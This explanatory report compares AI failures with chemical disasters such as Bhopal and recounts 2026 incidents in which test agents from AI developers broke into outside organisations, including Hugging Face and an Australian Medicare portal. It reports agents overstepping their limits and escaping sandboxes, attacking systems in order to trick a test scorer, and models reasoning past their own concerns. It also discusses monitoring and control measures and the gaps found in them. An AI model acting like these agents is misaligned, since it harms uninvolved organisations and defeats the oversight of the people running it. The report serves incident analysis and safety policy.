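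The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, part of the law's explanatory introduction, states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Its examples of these risks include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. The Seveso III directive on chemical plants requires safety distances, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't mention distance.

Wide reach alone doesn't meet the definition, however, because the definition also requires high-impact capabilities. The EU AI Act describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An older, cheaper model might therefore fall outside the definition even if thousands of firms used it and a single fault harmed them all.

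## AI agents that reached other organisations in 2026

A fault in a shared model mostly harms its users. An AI agent can also harm organisations that have never used it, because it can act on any machine it can reach over a network. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that agents they were testing had entered the computer systems of outside companies and, in OpenAI's case, of a foreign government. Neither company had intended this, and in most cases the victims hadn't noticed.

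### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards so they wouldn't affect the results. Between 9 and 13 July the models, acting as agents, carried out about 17,600 actions in an attack on Hugging Face and spent more than two and a half days inside its systems, according to The Record.

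OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the attack. They found about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages with one another, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The organisations concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

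The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of this kind. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models, according to an early report in The Record. Tampering could have been much worse, because an altered model would have reached everyone who downloaded it.

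OpenAI (2026) reported that during the attack the agents also used four accounts on four other online services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read what was in the remaining two. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal told Axios that the weakness was in the customer's code and that its own platform was unaffected (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

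Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again for help cancelling stolen credentials it had found during its own investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that it was looking at the same incident.

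OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Workers at Bhopal made a similar mistake when they saw the pressure rising and assumed the gauge was faulty.

### Anthropic's three cases

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation. All the runs were tests of hacking ability, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

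In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests, it did. The six runs affected three organisations, which Anthropic hasn't named:

- Four runs hit a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three cases.
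- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected some of that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. The model hadn't targeted the company and didn't know that it existed.
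- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of the three cases dates from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and tried to notify the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In September the company reported a fourth case of a model entering other people's systems without permission, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

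### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents.

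| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of past runs | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, began to look into the email | 84 |
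| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach | About 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. In its email, the company said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

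Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thinks it better to warn people even with partial information.

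Kwon agreed that the breach might not have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none.

### How many others there were

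By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That phrase is broad, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean a break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

Some of the other known cases look more like vandalism than burglary. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers then traced the agents to a dozen more websites, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had made close to 30 edits to a school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks.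 They had also requested one page of Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, and those requests left somebody's access key in a public log.

OpenAI confirmed the German case only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has denied that its lawyers pressured anyone.

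In November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public with inadequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The number of incidents also can't be compared directly with the 100 notices, because one incident can affect several organisations.

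The true total is probably higher than the known number. METR and Redwood studied only the week of 7 to 13 July, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company had set this limit itself. OpenAI is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, so few smaller developers could afford one like it. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios.

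### Network connections instead of nearness

A map would not have helped predict the victims of these agents, whereas a map of Bhopal marked with the wind direction would have shown fairly well who was in danger there. The Medicare portal belongs to an agency about 12,000 km from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and the agent could reach it because it was accessible to anyone on the internet.

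Moving to another location would not have protected any of these four organisations. The agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold material about the test, and to the Medicare portal because it held figures on medical spending. One company was harmed because of its name, and the security company was harmed because its job was to install unfamiliar software and check whether it was dangerous.

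But a connection alone isn't enough for harm. The research model at Anthropic scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one. A dense gas cloud harms nearly everyone outdoors in its path, whereas an agent can only enter systems where it can find a weakness. Good security therefore protects a network roughly as closed windows protect a house, and both have limits. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and the agents still got in.

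### Who noticed the harm

A leak of irritant gas is hard to miss, but the owner of a copied file may see nothing wrong because the original is still in place. At Bhopal, the plant manager learned of the leak from the city. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, twelve weeks late. Of the organisations described here in detail, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion itself.

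Some chemical harms are just as hard to notice at first, such as the dioxin at Seveso and the syrup in The Gambia, and some software failures are obvious at once, as CrowdStrike's was. How soon people notice a harm depends less on whether it involves chemicals or computers than on whether it causes immediate symptoms, which most of the agents' intrusions did not.

When victims can't see the harm, they depend on the developer to search its records for it. Anthropic began reading its transcripts on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day, and could tell each organisation what the model had done there. Nobody could reconstruct in that detail what each person at Bhopal had breathed. But the transcripts were already available in April, and nobody checked them for break-ins for three months.

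Detection has since become faster. After OpenAI began to monitor training runs in real time, it warned the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. However, California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

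### Whom to tell in another country

States can meet their duties under the UNECE convention because they can work out in advance which neighbours a chemical accident might affect. An AI developer can't make a similar prediction, because its agents might enter a system in almost any country.

OpenAI's first warning to Australia went to a public inbox because its staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical people, Kwon told the hearing. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia began dealing with the email, and about nine days before it reached the officials who coordinate the country's response to cyberattacks. An agreed contact point in each country would have shortened this part of the delay, but not the weeks OpenAI knew about the breach before it sent the warning.

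Kwon described OpenAI's disclosures as voluntary. After the German case, the company argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents, and on 16 September it published its own, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The Australian government is considering whether to make reporting compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government is also considering whether the Medicare breach broke Australian law, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

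A national law would settle whom a developer must tell in that country. But a developer whose agents had entered systems in 20 countries could face 20 sets of rules, with different deadlines and definitions of an incident. European governments had a similar problem with chemicals, and they did not sign the UNECE convention until six years after the Sandoz fire.

Courts face the same difficulty with borders. California's complaint cites the intrusions into Australian government websites but relies on Californian law. The state is asking for an injunction, an order to end the alleged danger and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, none of which would compensate anyone in Australia.

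### How much damage followed

No deaths or injuries from these incidents are known. In the worst confirmed cases, agents stole credentials, obtained private code and non-public statistics, and gained access to several hundred rows in a company's database. OpenAI's agents affected organisations in at least three countries, most of which kept operating and did not notice. By the definitions used for Bhopal, the incidents had wide reach and low severity.

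This record has gaps because most of it comes from the developers. California alleges that some of OpenAI's unpublished cases involved employees' personal data, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces these risks.

The damage was also small partly because the agents were after test material and statistics, and destroying data would not have helped them get either. They could have done much more, since they had complete control of at least one server at Hugging Face. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar breach at a bank or a hospital, where even an agent with no destructive aim might interrupt something people depend on. Nothing like that happened in the known cases, so they can't show how likely it is.

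Most of the serious intrusions also happened under unusual conditions, in tests where models were told to hack something and ran without the safeguards on the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. It regards its three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this view, the models did as they were told, and the people running the tests had wrongly told them that everything they could reach was simulated.

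That explanation works well for the research model, which stopped when it found that its target was real, but less well for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and never stopped for that reason, although in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet around it was fake. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of how it wants the model to behave. The open connection was an operational failure, but what the models did with it also depended on their judgement.

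OpenAI judged its own case more harshly, concluding that the attack on Hugging Face was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. Its agents had broken out of an isolated environment, whereas Anthropic's had found an open connection. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* makes the same distinction but gives more weight to what the cases had in common: the network let agents go beyond the limits in their instructions. Its author works for a security company, which has an interest in that diagnosis, but the diagnosis fits both sets of incidents.

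The Medicare breach is the hardest to explain by the unusual conditions of hacking tests. That agent also ran without the usual safeguards, but it had been asked to research medical spending, not to break into anything.

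## What can take the place of distance for AI

To protect the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have denied its agent an open internet connection, given it fewer permissions or stopped it sooner. Running the agent further from Australia would not have helped. The rules for chemical plants include rough counterparts to these three measures and to a fourth, avoiding reliance on a single supplier.

| Chemical measure | Counterpart for AI | What it limits | What it costs | What defeats it |
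|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | Isolated networks | Which systems a model can contact | Delays, and work that needs the internet | Wrong settings, unknown software flaws |
| Buffer zone | Gradual release, limited permissions | How many people and systems an early fault affects | Later benefits, blocked legitimate work | Faults that are rare or hard to recognise |
| Evacuation | Disconnecting the service, working by hand | How long the harm goes on | Lost service, staff kept in practice | Late detection, lost skills |
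| Keeping people and hazards apart | Varied suppliers | How many users fail together | Duplicate contracts and testing | Faults that suppliers share |

### Isolated networks

A developer can run a risky model on a network with no route to the internet, much as planners can put a dangerous plant on empty land. If something goes wrong, little is within range. But network separation can disappear much faster. Bhopal took years to grow around the pesticide plant, whereas one wrong setting can connect an isolated network to the internet. In Anthropic's three cases, a misunderstanding with a contractor was enough to break the isolation.

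Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence in its hacking tests. By default, these tests must now run in a sandbox, a computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers must check the isolation before every test. They also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has redesigned its research networks so that one breach doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. OpenAI says the work came at great cost and delayed its research.

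Isolation suits training and testing better than everyday use. An agent that researches medical spending needs to read websites, and one that books travel has to contact airlines. Developers can limit such an agent to approved sites, but they have to approve more sites as people give the agent new kinds of jobs.

Unlike gas, capable agents can also look for gaps in a barrier. In the autumn OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses,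 including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, but had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's record is a little more encouraging. The company searched recent tests run with its own sandbox tools and found models exploiting faulty settings, but none that had broken through to outside systems they weren't supposed to reach. A barrier that holds against current models may still fail against models that are better at hacking.

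### Gradual release and limited permissions

A buffer zone reduces the number of people within range of a leak. A developer can do something similar by releasing a model to a few testers first and adding users as evidence builds up. The developer can also restrict an agent to the files and tools its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes least privilege among ten principles for managing agents.

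Gradual release limits how far a fault spreads, and permissions can also limit how severe it is. An agent with read-only access to a company's calendar may misreport a meeting but can't delete one.

OpenAI used both methods for Astra, a model that it says can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI would give the advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned that the safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. The checks can also miss misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and separate monitoring software may catch some of the rest.

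How much a trial release reveals depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including a break-in. A 95 per cent chance would have required about 70,000 runs. The number needed could be higher, because four of the six break-ins involved the same misnamed target and so weren't independent.

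Testers also have to recognise the fault when they see it, which OpenAI failed to do when it trialled the flattering GPT-4o. Anthropic has said its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as its hacking incidents later did. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including an impossible task in a deliberately misconfigured environment. Such tests help catch known problems but may miss new kinds.

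### Disconnecting a service and working by hand

Evacuation moves people away from the gas, but with AI it is often easier to remove the hazard, by switching off the service or cutting an agent's access, and let people carry on without it. This limits how long the harm lasts, but only if somebody notices the problem and acts.

OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

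A training run on 20 September tested these arrangements when an agent that was supposed to be offline got through OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The automatic shut-off didn't work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The delay did little harm that time because the agent had sent only about 20 messages, but people near a leaking plant would have had only minutes to respond.

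Once a service is off, its users need another way to work. During the CrowdStrike outage, some airlines wrote out boarding passes by hand. Working by hand is slow, and the backlog outlasts the fault. Suppose an office receives 100 cases an hour and can handle only 20 of them without its AI system. After five hours offline, 400 cases are waiting. If the restored system can handle 110 an hour and new cases keep arriving at the same rate, clearing the backlog takes another 40 hours.

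Manual work also requires people who still know how to do it. The more an organisation saves on staff by using AI, the fewer people can step in when the AI fails, and those who remain get less practice. Regular drills would help, but they cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Casper and Mindermann report that a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention alone is not enough. They now treat preparing society for failures as a separate research priority.

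### Varied suppliers and smaller targets

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that even well-run organisations would sometimes fail, so governments should limit how much any one failure could destroy. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) he argued for storing smaller amounts of dangerous material in any one place, settling fewer people in risky areas and breaking up concentrations of economic power in vital industries. He applied the same reasoning to software, where Microsoft's dominance meant one attack could affect many computers. For AI, his reasoning supports spreading work across models from several suppliers.

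In EPA's chlorine table, a leak a tenth the size is dangerous about a third as far away, so it endangers about a ninth of the area. If a company replaces one large tank with ten a tenth the size in separate places, each as likely to fail as the large one, accidents become ten times as frequent. Each endangers about a ninth as many people, if people are spread evenly. The average harm stays about the same, but the worst accident is much smaller.

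Using different AI suppliers does the same for the 1,000 firms in the earlier example, as long as the suppliers fail independently. A smaller worst case matters most when failures do more damage by happening at once, for instance if every hospital in a city loses its booking system on the same day.

A single firm can also keep a second supplier on standby. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from a flaw they share, the standby cuts the firm's risk only by about half. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so a standby probably helps less against wrong answers than against ordinary outages, which may be much more independent between suppliers.

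A buyer also has to check that two products with different names don't run on the same model. Using several suppliers means testing each one and trusting more companies with confidential data, and a small supplier may have weaker security than a large one. A firm that takes on this work and risk gets only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to others who would have suffered from a simultaneous failure. Governments therefore have a reason to encourage variety in the AI that essential services use, instead of leaving it to each buyer.

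### Withdrawing a model

AI has a large advantage over gas once something has gone wrong, because a developer that hosts its own model can replace it for every user through the network that spread the fault. OpenAI did this when it restored an older version of GPT-4o. Nobody can recover a chlorine cloud, and even after Indian inspectors traced the contaminated cough syrup, they had to go and collect the bottles.

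Withdrawing a model disrupts everyone who depends on it, including those the fault never affected. A hospital that loses its software is in a similar position to the carmakers after the fire at Marl. Developers can reduce the disruption by keeping an older version ready, as long as that version is safe.

A correction also can't undo what has already happened. PyPI took about an hour to remove the harmful package that Anthropic's model had published, and by then the package had run on 15 systems. The developer's fix does little for someone who has already acted on bad medical advice or whose private data an agent has copied.

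If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't control or correct the stolen copy either. In April Anthropic judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

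The size of a model's weights file gives defenders some time. If the weights take up one terabyte and the network lets data out at no more than 10 megabytes a second, copying the whole file would take about 28 hours, during which a monitor might detect the theft. Once the thief has the file, they can make more copies without access to the developer's network.

### Open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights deliberately give up the ability to withdraw a model. They can post a corrected version or take down the original, but nobody has to delete the copies already downloaded. Casper and Mindermann describe the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. They also report that downloadable models have contributed to many cases of misuse.

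Most of the protection therefore has to come before release. Carefully filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to strip out. Researchers are also working on ways to remove dangerous abilities from a trained model, but they still need methods that survive retraining.

Developers can also test the worst case by retraining a copy of a model to cause harm. OpenAI did this with biological and hacking tasks before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and judged that even the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Neither approach helps with a danger that people discover only after release.

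For now, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones, depending on the ability. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its highest level of hacking capability. If the lag holds for hacking, a comparable open-weight model could appear between December 2026 and September 2027. This range is very uncertain because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real attacks, but it suggests how long defenders might have to repair their systems.

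Open weights also have benefits, including for safety. Researchers can study the models directly. A firm that runs its own copy keeps working when a hosted service goes down, and a wider choice of models makes it easier to follow Perrow's advice. The case against publishing weights is strongest for models with dangerous abilities that defenders can't yet counter.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

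A plant can remove a danger by no longer making the chemical that causes it. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2026 when they paused parts of their training and testing. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results.

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products were continuing by then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

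OpenAI had also slowed work on Astra, which had no part in the attack. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped training on higher-risk tasks for several weeks. By 31 August the tests were running again under the new rules and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk tasks remained on hold until staff could review them or monitoring improved.

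An experiment gave Anthropic a reason to look for the source of misbehaviour in its training tasks. It trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible, and in simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The result supports fixing such tasks before training continues, though Anthropic doesn't claim they are the only cause of misbehaviour.

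OpenAI's second pause followed the escape of 20 September. The company stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, had decided to halt all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, starting from the escape, but only six of those days came after the announcement of the wider pause.

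Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the problem and restart as soon as possible (Exame, *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes*, 2026). Her doubt was reasonable, since the September escape happened after the August repairs. But that escape was far milder than the attack on Hugging Face. Better controls could explain the difference, though two incidents are too few to tell.

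Stopping a training run is simpler than shutting down some chemical plants. The styrene at Visakhapatnam needed cooling even while the factory was idle, whereas stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. But pausing training does not stop any model already in use.

In November Anthropic announced a longer delay without a specific incident prompting it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and may wait longer. A newly trained model will have to wait 14 days before it can help build its successor (Qatar Day, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures*). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

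All these pauses were voluntary. Anthropic had promised to stop training if a model's abilities outgrew its controls, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary halts between rival states can last, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt and neither side can verify what the other is doing. A company that stops for a few weeks to repair its own systems faces less of that problem, because the repairs are useful to it whatever its rivals do, but a pause of many months is harder to sustain alone.

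OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more regular check, in which a developer would have to explain in writing why any frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI treats the standards of aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

### Where physical distance still matters

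Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centres far from cities, but for a different reason than for chemical plants. They expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give one country overwhelming power, which could mean anything from hacking to missile strikes. Nuclear powers placed missile silos away from large cities, and remote data centres would likewise keep city residents out of the line of fire.

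The distance would protect people from an attack on the data centre but would not contain a faulty model inside, which would have the same network connections in a desert as in a city. An attack could also interrupt services for users everywhere, however few people lived nearby. The proposal's value depends on how likely such strikes are, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think they are probably unnecessary because hacking could disable a project with less risk of war.

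Distance also protects people when an AI system controls a machine that can hurt only those close to it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. It was no danger to people a street away, but other Cruise cars ran the same software and could have made the same mistake elsewhere. Cruise suspended its driverless service across the United States later that month and later recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

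## Which conclusions from chemical plants still hold for AI

AI systems differ from chemical plants in many ways besides how far their failures reach. Most of these differences don't affect the conclusions people draw from Bhopal, and the lack of a safe distance from AI failures may not affect every conclusion either. Philosophers who study reasoning by analogy have suggested how to tell which conclusions a difference affects.

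### When a difference damages an analogy

An argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in some respects and infers that a further feature of the first also belongs to the second. Counting likenesses and differences is a poor way to judge such an argument because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, many of them have no bearing on the conclusion.

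One of its examples comes from the law. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer could be liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that the maker could foresee that carelessness might hurt her, and that she had no chance to examine the drink. A later court applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. The reason for the first decision covered both cases, although lifts have almost nothing in common with ginger beer. Another court refused to apply the principle to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects.

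In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed general conditions for a sound analogy. Two of them were that the features in question must be causally connected and that the two cases must have no known essential difference. For example, physicists had learned a lot about heat by treating it as a fluid, but on Hesse's account that analogy failed once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, can be created and destroyed. According to the encyclopedia, the second condition is too strict, because nobody can say which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is meant to prove.

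Paul Bartha's 2010 test for analogies starts with the conclusion and sets two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the original case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it. Applying the test to Bhopal means working out why a conclusion is true of chemical plants, then checking whether that reason depends on the harm staying near the plant.

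Some differences between the two things being compared make an argument stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer and so less like Antarctica.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, discusses the philosopher John Norton's view that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject and that no general test can replace them. The disagreement matters little here, since Bartha's test also requires us to examine the facts about gas and software.

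### The argument from possibility

Set out in steps, the argument from possibility is:

1. One failure at one plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people.
2. It could do so because the plant held something deadly that could get to thousands of people. It made no difference how many other plants existed or how many farmers used the pesticide.
3. One AI system could also do severe harm to a large number of people.
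4. So AI could cause a catastrophe before most people and firms have adopted it.

In the second premise, distance only limits the harm. The gas killed thousands even though it thinned out within a few kilometres. An AI failure can spread further, so the difference in reach strengthens the argument and is not a reason to reject it.

However, the third premise requires severity as well as reach, and Bhopal is not evidence that AI failures can be severe. Chemists knew that methyl isocyanate was a poison. The break-ins by AI agents at other organisations in 2026 had wide reach but are not known to have killed anyone. Evidence that AI could kill thousands has to come from studying AI, for instance by testing what models can do in hacking or biology.

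Bhopal is only a counterexample to the objection that a technology has to be everywhere before it can do great damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable from those that only make it worth investigating, and the analogy between Bhopal and AI is of the second kind.

The argument from possibility depends on failures that harm people who don't use the system, such as an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers or a single user who gets a model's help with a weapon. A fault that harms only a product's users can't cause a catastrophe until the product is widely used. CrowdStrike's update, for example, crashed millions of computers because millions had the program installed.

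### Gas needs only lungs

Toxic gas harms anyone who breathes it, but an AI system's text and commands hurt nobody until a machine carries them out or a person acts on them. For example, an agent could enter Australia's Medicare portal only because Australia had put the portal on the internet. So even if an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the spread of AI, it may well depend on the spread of computers.

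An AI disaster depends on computers having already spread, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. The Bhopal disaster also depended on settlements having already grown up around the plant. Computers are already in hospitals, banks and power grids, so an AI developer doesn't have to wait for them to spread.

The objection is stronger against severity. To injure someone, an agent has to get out of its own network, find a weakness in another, reach equipment that matters and do something harmful with it before the staff step in. It could be stopped at any of these steps. But an agent can try many targets. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 in a single run. If only one target in 100,000 were both open to attack and able to hurt people, an agent that tried 9,000 at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding at least one. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented,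 and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress. It argues that most people's adoption hardly matters, because AI's effects will depend mainly on three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious ones, such as hospitals choosing software to detect sepsis. While hospitals deliberated, doctors began using ChatGPT on their own, and the reply cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions.

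That survey is weak evidence of heavy use, since a doctor who tried ChatGPT once may count as much as one who relies on it daily. But the point about bold users is sound, and it fits Bhopal, where the caution of other MIC producers did not protect the people living beside the one careless plant. The reply's example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025 and posted abuse for hours. The incident shows how carelessly a large company can release a model, but not that the result can be deadly.

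### The argument from management

The second argument has a different weak point:

1. Chemical plants can cause disasters, but regulation has made disasters rare enough for the industry to carry on.
2. Regulation did this through a number of measures, some of which rely on distance.
3. The same measures, or close counterparts, would work for AI.
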